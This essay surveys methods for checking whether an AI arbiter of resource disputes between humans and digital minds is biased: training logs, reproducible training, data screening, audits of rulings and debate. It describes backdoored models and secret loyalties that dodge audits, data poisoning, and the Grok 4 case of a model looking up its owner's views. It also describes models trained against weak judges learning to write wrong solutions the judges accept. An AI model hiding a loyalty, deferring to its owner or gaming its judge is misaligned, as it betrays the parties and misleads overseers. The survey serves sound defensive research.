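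However, the auditor needs examples already marked as triggering the hidden behaviour, and someone who only suspects that an arbiter is biased has no such examples. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a condition, not discovering that one exists. It also doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because that theorem concerns a trainer who controls the random choices made in training. The parties therefore have good reason to ask how the developer produced the weights as well as examine the weights themselves.

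### Taking the random choices away from the developer

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three ways to stop a developer from misusing the random choices. The party checking the model can supply them, the developer can prove that it made them honestly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

The two sides could jointly create the seed from which a program generates every random choice in the training. Each side picks a long secret number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number and everyone checks it against the hash. The seed is the sum of the two numbers. If either side picked its number at random, the seed is random too, so neither has to trust the other. The side that reveals second can work out the seed first and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should penalize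 refusal. The developer should also commit to the data and code before anyone knows the seed, so that it can't tailor them to the seed.

The developer must then show that it used the seed and ran the agreed training. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which the developer publishes codes that commit it to the data and starting weights, and a proof that training on them produced the finished weights. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and large language models have many thousands of times as many.

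Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out a more serious limit, which is that these remedies suit a developer that only supplies computing power for a procedure someone else has chosen. A developer that also supplies the expertise can choose a biased procedure and then prove that it followed that procedure faithfully. An arbiter's developer would probably supply both, so the two sides would need their own experts to examine the procedure before training began.

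### Removing a disposition without finding it

People can sometimes remove a hidden disposition, or limit its effects, without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for problems whose correct answers have a suitable structure. Its methods need only black-box access and are inspired by problems where anyone can work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

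For example, suppose the agreed rule awards 2 kilowatt-hours for each unit of need, and a claimant needs 130 units. A clerk picks a random number, say 57, and asks the arbiter about claims of 187 and 57 units. The arbiter awards 374 and 114 kilowatt-hours, and the clerk subtracts the second from the first to get the correct award of 260. If the arbiter had a hidden disposition to cheat on claims of exactly 130 units, it would not receive that number. The clerk can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer, in case one of them triggers a different wrong answer.

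Rulings on written evidence have no obvious structure of this kind. The clerk could reword every file before the arbiter read it. This might break up a trigger phrase, but nobody could prove that it had. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a similar defence, which adds random noise to a model's input. That defence works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change triggers the hidden behaviour, and a developer who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it. They also showed that some hidden dispositions survive further training.

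### A log that reveals tampering

If the two sides can't prevent a hidden disposition or remove it, they can look for its cause in the training history. The developer would need to log, for each step of training, which examples it used, with what settings, and what the weights were before and after. To make tampering evident, it gives each entry a code, computed by a hash function H from the entry itself and the code before it:

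cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

If someone later alters entry 500, its code and every later code change. Each side can detect this by keeping only the latest code. A digital party whose host could alter its memory would want the codes published somewhere the host doesn't control.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend further protections, including write-once storage and a rule that several people must approve any change to the training data. They also recommend logging every filter the developer applies to the data, but warn that saving everything at every step would probably take too much storage. One copy of a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would take up 200,000 terabytes. The codes for those steps, at 32 bytes each, would take up about three megabytes. A developer could therefore log a code for the weights at every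 step and save full copies only occasionally.

The codes reveal changes made after the developer wrote the log, but the log could have been false from the start. A developer could record one set of examples while training on another. To rule this out, an auditor has to repeat some of the training.

### Why training runs do not repeat exactly

Even an honest developer who repeats a training run with the same data, code and seed can end up with slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trace this to rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then loses the other 0.4 the same way and ends with 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Chips divide long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different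 orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that an auditor often doesn't fully know the hardware and software details that affect the result.

Differences accumulate over a long run, but short stretches are nearly repeatable. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore has the developer commit to a starting point and a sequence of examples, so that an auditor can repeat a few steps and compare the results. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a similar comparison. The auditor loads the saved weights W₀ from the start of a stretch, trains on the recorded examples and obtains new weights Ŵ. If the developer reported W₁ for the end of the stretch, the auditor calculates

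‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / [(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) / 2],

which is the disagreement as a proportion of the average distance that the weights moved. The auditor accepts the stretch if this number is below an agreed tolerance. A strict tolerance would fail honest developers because of rounding, but a loose one would leave room for a small deliberate change.

Donaghy and colleagues avoid the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights and published its data, its code and its weights from every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, down to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they plan to have many volunteers check different steps. In this dispute, each side might want its own members to check every step so that it doesn't have to rely on its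 opponent for any of them.

Exactly repeatable training took about five times as long as training with ordinary software, and it relied on a library of operations owned by Gensyn, the company behind the model. An exact match also doesn't show that the developer chose the starting weights honestly, though having both sides generate the seed together would solve that problem.

### How much of the training to repeat

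Repeating everything would cost at least as much as the original training, so auditors would usually repeat a random sample of steps. If they repeat 1% of the steps and the developer tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of detection is about 10% if the developer tampered with 10 training steps, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A developer who could plant a bias in very few steps would probably go undetected.

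Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less computation and covers the whole run. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. The auditor can therefore take a few examples from each stretch of training and check whether the model's predictions of them improved more during that stretch than its predictions of texts the developer kept out of training. In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, the test detected invented copies of the weights and stretches where the developer had skipped some of the declared examples.

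The test can't reveal extra examples that the developer left out of the record, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to try. Auditors can look for stretches of training where the weights moved unusually far and repeat those, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected. They also set the training order with a seed taken from a hash of the data and a number that the developer chooses. Changing even one example would completely change that order, so the developer can't easily find a false data set that fits the same run. But the developer can still choose among about four billion numbers, so an arbiter's developer should use one that both sides drew together.

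The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the data do not exist until training is under way. A developer could well use reinforcement learning to turn a general language model into an arbiter. The method might then confirm how the model learned general knowledge but not how it learned to judge.

To detect undeclared data, Liu and Sharma use a recording program that runs alongside the training. At every update, it stores a code for the data and a short mathematical summary of the weights, then signs the entry and links it to the previous one. It also repeats 1% of the updates as training proceeds. The summary after one update must match the summary before the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights between updates. In tests, the method almost always detected additions, removals and substitutions that were large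 enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Anyone can also query the finished record to check whether a particular text was in the training data.

The fast version of the method works only if the developer cannot forge or alter the sealed recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. An opponent in a dispute over a large share of the world's energy might not accept this assumption. A slower version replaces that assumption with a cryptographic proof.

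| Method | Largest model the researchers trained | Cost | Main weakness for an arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million weights | 1.3% of the cost of training, plus any repeated stretches | Misses small additions; excludes reinforcement learning |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more training time | Relies on a sealed program |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | About five times the training time | Relies on one company's software |

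All these models are far smaller than the leading language models. The costs might also differ for an arbiter, because its training would probably include several stages and perhaps several companies' data.

### Screening the data

Once auditors trust the record, they can search it for examples that might have taught the arbiter to favour one side. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model rarely revealed a narrow loyalty. Screening its training data worked better, although that result comes from only a few flagged examples.

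Screening becomes harder as the amount of data grows. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. They estimate that if a filter caught 99.9% of such documents, an attacker would need a thousand times as many, which would still be only about 0.0003% of a very large model's training text. A stricter filter would also remove more harmless text, which could make the model less capable.

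The two sides could examine an arbiter's sample rulings much more closely than its general training text, because there would be far less to read. They could also add a copy of each ruling with the human and digital parties swapped, along with their awards. The arbiter would then not learn from the rulings that the same claim deserves a larger award when one side makes it, at least where the facts could be true of either. The general text is harder to balance. Humans wrote most of today's text, and a digital party might reasonably worry about that even if the developer had been honest. Auditors could learn from a complete record what the arbiter had read, but they would still need swap tests to find out whether it had become biased.

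Some data can pass on a bias without containing anything that looks biased. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on harmless-looking data from another model can acquire that model's traits, even if the data have nothing to do with those traits. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no method for detecting such data by inspection, so they recommend recording which model generated each example. An arbiter's auditors would especially want to know whether any of its training data came from a related model that served one of the parties. If so, a trait could have passed to the arbiter, but the record would not show that one had.

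### If both sides retrained the arbiter

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that both parties might inspect all the data and feedback that went into a model, then retrain it from scratch to confirm that they got the same weights. He compared this to checking a program's source code and then compiling it. He acknowledged that the parties might refuse to hand over their data in many of the most important cases. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for verifying training, also expects developers to refuse and concludes that the checks must work without direct access to the data.

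Shulman thought Wiblin was too optimistic. People have deliberately planted flaws in open-source programs, where anyone can read the code, and even a history of every change and every team meeting might not reveal them. But he said that such information "certainly helps", because each extra record is another place where a cheat might make a mistake.

Retraining the arbiter can test the record, but it will reproduce any bias that came from the data. If the sample rulings favoured humans, or a related model had passed on a hidden trait, both sides could retrain the arbiter and obtain identical weights, yet it would still be biased. They would have ruled out only undeclared data and undeclared changes to the weights.

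The two sides could retrain the model and use the new version as the arbiter, so its weights wouldn't have to match the original's. They would draw a new random seed together, train on the data they had examined, and discard the original model. Anything the developer had hidden in the original weights or random choices would be gone, though biases in the data or code could remain. A digital party on rented hardware would also need a way to confirm that the training was done as agreed, such as joint inspection of the machines.

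### Confirming which model gives the rulings

Checking how the approved arbiter was trained would be useless if the operator replaced it with another model. Forethought, a research organisation, suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent such replacements. In a rough research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), it suggests that replacing a widely used model is probably easier than corrupting its training data.

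Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing a hash of the model in use with the hash of the approved version. They also warn that someone could replace the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each case. An arbiter with the approved weights could still favour one side if its operator told it to, so the hash should cover the instructions too.

A dishonest operator could calculate the hash from the approved file while running a different model. Unless the hardware reports what it is running, auditors need to check the rulings. An auditor trusted by both sides could keep a copy of the approved arbiter, give it the same files and random seed for a sample of cases, and compare its output with the official rulings. *DiFR* (2025) explains that exact matches are possible if the model, software and type of chip stay the same and the software is designed for repeatable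 results. In ordinary commercial use, the order of the calculations can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling, so even an honest operator's outputs may differ slightly from the auditor's. An arbiter that hears 10,000 cases a year could probably run on dedicated machines with repeatable software, even if each ruling took longer. The auditor could then treat any mismatch as a reason to suspend the ruling and investigate.

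## What the rulings of working arbiters show

Anyone who can read an arbiter's rulings can look for patterns of bias in them. Researchers have studied human judges and arbitrators this way for decades. The parties could use the same methods on an AI arbiter, but they shouldn't expect its biases to be the same size as a human's, because people and language models may become biased for different reasons.

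### Judges with a tie to one party

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has 15 permanent judges, no two of them from the same country. A state with no judge of its own nationality on the court may appoint one for its case. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) analysed the judges' votes and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time.

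All the judges in a case hear the same arguments, so the votes of those with no tie to either state give a rough measure of how strong each side's arguments were. If a state's own judge supports it much more often than those judges do, the strength of its cases can't explain the difference.

Judges also favoured states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, studied cases from 2005 to 2016 and again found that judges favoured their own states, as well as states that shared their language. Resembling a party was apparently enough to influence a judge's vote. So the human side of a resource dispute might worry if the arbiter and the digital party had similar designs or training.

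These voting records don't show whether being appointed changes a judge's mind, because a state will pick someone whose views it already likes, and that person might have voted the same way without the appointment. Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev tested this in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017). They gave arbitration professionals around the world a hypothetical case and randomly varied which party had appointed them. The arbitrators tended to favour the party that had appointed them, and their existing views could not explain this because the assignment was random. An auditor could repeat the experiment on an AI arbiter by changing the line in its instructions about who appointed it or who pays for it.

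### Parties that keep coming back

Many American employers require workers to take disputes to private arbitration. A large employer may need an arbitrator many times and a worker only once, so an arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please the employer. *Employment Arbitration: The Repeat Player Effect* (Lisa Bingham, 1997) examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994. Workers won 71% of cases against employers who appeared once, but 16% against employers who appeared repeatedly.

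*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Alexander Colvin, 2011) used more data, because California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about employment cases. It covers 1,213 awards in cases run by the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider. Workers won 31.6% of cases against one-time employers and 16.9% against repeat employers. They won 12% of cases where the same employer and arbitrator had met more than once, compared with 23.4% of other cases.

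Arbitrators who hope for repeat business would produce this pattern, but so would employers who settle strong claims. Suppose workers bring 100 claims against a large company, 40 of them valid, and the company settles 30 of the valid ones. The arbitrator then hears 70 claims, of which 10 are valid. Even if every ruling is correct, workers win only 14% of them.

Christopher Drahozal and Samantha Zyontz found signs of such screening in *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations*. Under one definition of a repeat business, consumers won something in 43% of claims against repeat businesses and 56% of claims against others. The evidence suggested that repeat businesses were better at settling strong claims. Under a more traditional definition, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

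In a dispute between humans and digital minds, either side could be the repeat player. A company that hosts digital minds might appear every week. A digital party with many copies could have them take part in thousands of cases and pool what they learned, while a small town might appear once. The operator of an AI arbiter may want to keep its best customers, even though the arbiter itself earns no fees.

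### Why a biased arbiter can show even results

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) gives a more general reason to distrust win rates. Parties who agree about how a case will end have little reason to pay for a ruling, so they settle. The cases that remain are hard to predict, and each side tends to win about half of them, whatever standard the judge applies.

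Suppose humans and digital minds have 1,000 disputes over electricity, and we score the strength of the human claim in each from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly. An impartial arbiter finds for the humans when the score is above 50, and a biased one when it is above 30. Both sides know how the arbiter tends to rule, so they can predict the result unless the score is within 10 points of the arbiter's cut-off. They settle every predictable dispute in favour of the side that would have won.

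| | Impartial arbiter | Arbiter biased towards humans |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the disputes that reach a ruling | 40 to 60 | 20 to 40 |
| Number of rulings | 200 | 200 |
| Rulings that humans win | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Settlements in favour of humans | 400 | 600 |
| Settlements in favour of digital minds | 400 | 200 |
| All disputes that end in favour of humans | 500 | 700 |

The humans win half the rulings under either arbiter, but the digital minds lose 200 more disputes under the biased one. They lose 100 of these in rulings and give up the other 100 in settlements because they know the arbiter would rule against them. A study of the rulings alone would miss the losses in settlements.

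An impartial arbiter can also produce uneven results. Priest and Klein's argument for a 50% win rate assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake in a ruling. If the humans feared a bad precedent more than the digital parties did, they might settle every case they had a serious chance of losing, and would then win most of the cases that reached a ruling.

Win rates can still provide some evidence of bias. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that settlement usually hides only part of the difference between legal standards. In the example, it hides all of the difference because the scores are spread evenly. If more disputes scored between 30 and 40 than between 20 and 30, humans would win more than half of the biased arbiter's rulings. But to tell whether the arbiter was biased, the parties would need to know how strong the claims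 were.

### Comparisons that reveal more

Random assignment removes much of this problem. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in their results probably come from the judges themselves. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared American immigration judges' asylum decisions. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. The choice of judge clearly mattered a great deal, but we can't tell from these rates which judge was closer to the law.

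Two AI arbiters from different developers could share cases in the same way. The operator would have to keep each assignment secret until the parties could no longer settle. Otherwise the parties would settle different cases depending on which arbiter they expected, and the two sets of rulings would not be comparable.

Random selection helps less if the parties can then reject candidates. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 disputes between investors and financial firms in which both sides chose from a randomly generated list of arbitrators. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were still 40% more likely to be chosen than those who tended to favour consumers, apparently because the firms knew more about the candidates' records. If humans and digital minds chose from a list of AI arbiters, the side better at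 analysing past rulings would have a similar advantage.

With AI, the parties could also have a second arbiter rule on every file without its ruling taking effect. As with the panel at the International Court of Justice, both arbiters would see the same case. Suppose that over 500 files the official arbiter awards humans an average of 55% and the second awards them 47%. At least one must be departing from the agreed rule, and the parties could start by reading the files on which the two arbiters differ most. If the arbiters agreed, they might still share a bias, such as the preference for AI writing that models from several developers have shown.

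If there is only one arbiter, the parties can compare its rulings in similar real disputes involving human and digital parties. They might compare the rulings for a human clinic and a digital archive that each asked for 500 megawatt-hours, had similar needs under the agreed rule and had no other supplier. Unlike the two versions in a swap test, real disputes never match perfectly, and the remaining differences may have affected the rulings. Whoever pairs the disputes should do so without seeing the rulings, to avoid choosing pairs that support one side.

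The rulings just after an unannounced change in the arbiter are especially informative, because the parties haven't yet adjusted which disputes they settle. Suppose the operator in the electricity example replaced the impartial arbiter with the biased one without telling anyone. The parties would keep sending it disputes with scores from 40 to 60, and humans would win all of them. Once both sides had learned how the new arbiter ruled, the humans' win rate would fall back to 50%, even though the arbiter was still biased. An auditor who looked only at the long-run average could easily miss the change.

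### AI arbitration in use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The system takes two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that it was trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, published in The Verge, reports that it uses OpenAI's models.

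A human arbitrator decides every case in the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator system. The AI first summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties correct its summaries. The human arbitrator then edits the AI's list of key issues and comments on its analysis of each. The AI drafts an award, which the human can change before signing. *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft. So they can't tell how much the human changed. If a contractor suspected the AI of favouring building owners, the contractor couldn't tell from the final award whether the human had corrected a bias, missed it or introduced one.

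The American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance at the AAA* calls for systems that mitigate bias and support fair outcomes. The figures the AAA advertises for the service concern speed and cost, with cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing 35–45% less. The AAA came closer to a measure of fairness when it told Feiner that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with one another as with the AI.

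That comparison leaves out the direction of the disagreements. Two human arbitrators might disagree on 20 cases in 100, with each more favourable to the contractor in 10 of them. An AI might also disagree with a human arbitrator on 20 cases in 100, but be more favourable to the contractor in all 20. The rate of disagreement is the same, but only the AI consistently leans towards one side.

Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, ask which awards the system learned from and who won them. Under the selection argument, even an equal split of wins between the two sides wouldn't show that the awards were impartial, because past awards come only from disputes that the parties failed to settle. If the awards were biased, the AI could learn the bias from them.

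The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator had not yet issued an award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that month that many lawyers were reluctant to go first. The AAA had been advertising savings since before the launch, and its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to "early testing". The law firm Dechert expected the service to expand to other kinds of dispute later in 2026.

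The AAA has also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives a party a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might decide its case. A similar tool for a resource arbiter would let each side test the arbiter easily. It would also help the parties predict rulings, so more disputes would settle. If both sides in the electricity example could predict any result more than 2 points from the cut-off, only 40 of the 1,000 disputes would reach a ruling, and the public record would grow much more slowly.

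Confidentiality makes human arbitrators' use of AI hard to study. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that nobody knows how common the practice is. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian court has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious errors, such as invented sources.

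Colvin's study was possible only because a law forced providers to publish data. Humans and digital minds could write a similar duty into their agreement and extend it to settlements, which may hide much of any bias. They should also agree on what happens if the published data reveal bias. American courts can overturn an award for an arbitrator's "partiality", but Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that the word presupposes a human arbitrator. On that view, a party could prove that an AI arbiter was biased and still lack a clear legal remedy.

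Fortuna Arbitration offers a more automated service, Arbitrus.ai. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) applied it to 100 hypothetical scenarios and graded its opinions. They report two ungrounded sources but no hallucinations or incomplete responses, and say it performs as well as human arbitrators. Gandall is the company's chief executive and McLaren its chief technology officer, so they were testing their own product.

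Those three counts measure whether an opinion is complete and properly sourced. An arbiter could score perfectly on all of them and still always find for the party that pays its operator. Even finding no hallucinations in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The company could test for bias by running a swap test on the same 100 scenarios and publishing the results.

### A model that looked up its owner's views

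A model can also defer to its owner without anyone planning it. In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The product displayed the model's searches, and users noticed that it was looking for posts on the subject by Elon Musk, who controlled xAI.

The programmer Simon Willison repeated the question and saw the same kind of search. He found no instruction in the model's system prompt to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so searched for Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own. When Willison changed the wording to ask whom "one" should support, the model ran several general searches and produced a much longer answer.

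xAI gave a similar explanation. It said that Grok reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI treated this as a fault and changed the model's instructions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views as evidence that the risk deserves study, alongside loyalties that researchers have planted on purpose.

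Grok was answering political questions rather than deciding a dispute, but an arbiter could make the same inference. It might know which company built it, and that company might own the hardware the digital party runs on. If the case file left room for judgement, the arbiter could look for the company's position without being told to. Asking "What does the agreement require?" instead of "What do you think is fair?" might reduce the risk, though the parties would have to test both wordings.

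Users could identify the cause quickly because they could see the searches. The answers alone would have been much weaker evidence, since a model can agree with Musk for many other reasons. An arbiter should therefore log every source it consults and let both sides read the log. Limiting the arbiter to the case file would stop it from searching for its owner's views, but it might still remember them from training.

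### What a record adds, and when it comes too late

Real rulings can reveal problems that tests before the appointment missed. An arbiter may behave well in tests because it recognises them, but in real disputes its decisions affect the parties. The parties' submissions also contain arguments and untidy facts that testers did not think to invent. As rulings accumulate, they can show whether the arbiter decides differently after an update or once one side has learned which arguments persuade it.

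The record will be thinnest for large disputes, because there are few of them. If the arbiter heard ten a year and all of them could be paired, the parties would need almost 40 years to collect the 196 pairs needed to detect a bias of 0.02 under the assumptions used earlier. A larger bias would show up sooner, but the first few rulings could divide most of the land or computing hardware before anyone had enough evidence to object.

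The parties can correct some rulings later. If the arbiter gave the humans too much electricity in March, it could give the digital minds more in April. But if it let a host erase the only copies of a thousand digital minds to free storage, no later ruling could bring them back. A ruling that left a hospital without power could kill patients. Even a transfer of hardware that is reversible in principle may be hard to undo if the winner uses the hardware to become too powerful for anyone to force its return.

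The parties could begin with small disputes and short-term awards, such as a month's electricity, and give the arbiter more power as its record grows. This would expose a bias that affects ordinary rulings, but not a hidden loyalty that appears only when the stakes are high. A thousand fair rulings on monthly electricity would therefore be weak evidence that the arbiter would be fair when dividing land permanently. If a dispute like that came first, the parties would have to rely on the earlier tests or postpone the irreversible part of the ruling.

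## Checks open to the side with less access or skill

A party that has neither the weights nor the skill to interpret them can still ask the arbiter to justify a ruling. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argued that such questioning can work even on a more capable system that nobody trusts, because it can be easier to check a demonstration than to produce one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone told they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, an arbiter might search billions of timetables for one that supplies 300 users without overloading a power line. The losing side could check the result by adding up the demand in each hour.

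Shulman describes a state whose AI models lag behind a rival's. The state's models would cross-examine the rival's stronger ones under rules that make lying hard, such as requirements to keep answers consistent, film every experiment and announce hypotheses before collecting data. To find rules that work, researchers could reward a strong model for getting lies past a weaker judge, and tighten the rules until the model failed. Shulman cited an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide security flaws in its solutions to programming problems. The safeguards helped but let some flaws through.

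In a resource dispute, the weaker side could ask the arbiter, before it learns which side has which needs, how it would weigh each kind of need. Its ruling should then match its answer.

Even under such questioning, an arbiter can mislead without stating anything false. Shulman describes journalists who assemble true statements so that readers reach a false conclusion. An arbiter could do the same by citing every fact that supports the human claim and few that support the digital one. A questioner who doesn't know the missing facts can't ask about them.

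### Debate before a weaker judge

A second capable system could point out what the first omitted. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their proposal, two models argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right.

Suppose a ruling depends on a false total from 1,024 electricity meters. The debater who defends the total must split it into two subtotals of 512 meters each. If they add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the opponent chooses a false one for the debater to split again. After ten rounds only one meter is left, and the judge can read it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE,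 a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for that judge to solve alone. Real debaters may fall short of this because the opponent has to know which half is false.

In an early experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helps less when the judge can read the text too, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Part of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence from the text, which may be what a party without access needs most.

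In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study gave judges no hidden text. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the statement the researchers had assigned it.

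| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped people, but they were still often wrong. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and people who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

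The single adviser is the closest match to Shulman's cross-examination, and it helped neither people nor Claude Sonnet 4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found judges did worse with one adviser than with two debaters when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A weaker party should therefore want a capable opponent for the arbiter as well as the right to question it.

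Debate may help partisan judges less. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about the topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. If one side of a resource dispute had trained the judge, a debate could leave the judge even more convinced of that side's existing view.

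Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

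Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the parties could test both conditions on sample disputes before relying on debate. They might also save time by leaving out rebuttals, which added no measurable benefit.

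Training can teach a system to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as its reward. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the trained model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

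In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults.

The weaker side also has to find a critic. If it uses a copy of the arbiter, a hidden loyalty could lead the copy to leave out the best objections. Kenton and colleagues found that the rewards of debate could overcome instructions to misbehave. But those instructions were in the prompt, and a loyalty in the weights might be harder to overcome. A critic from another developer would avoid that particular loyalty but might overlook the same mistakes as the arbiter.

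### When separate systems agree

Shulman also suggests comparing systems that rival groups have built or examined for themselves. He imagines computer scientists on the political left and right who each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability to find what it represents as true. If the answers match, people who can't follow the technical work still have a reason to believe them. He compares this to how scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs, although their religions have incompatible creation stories.

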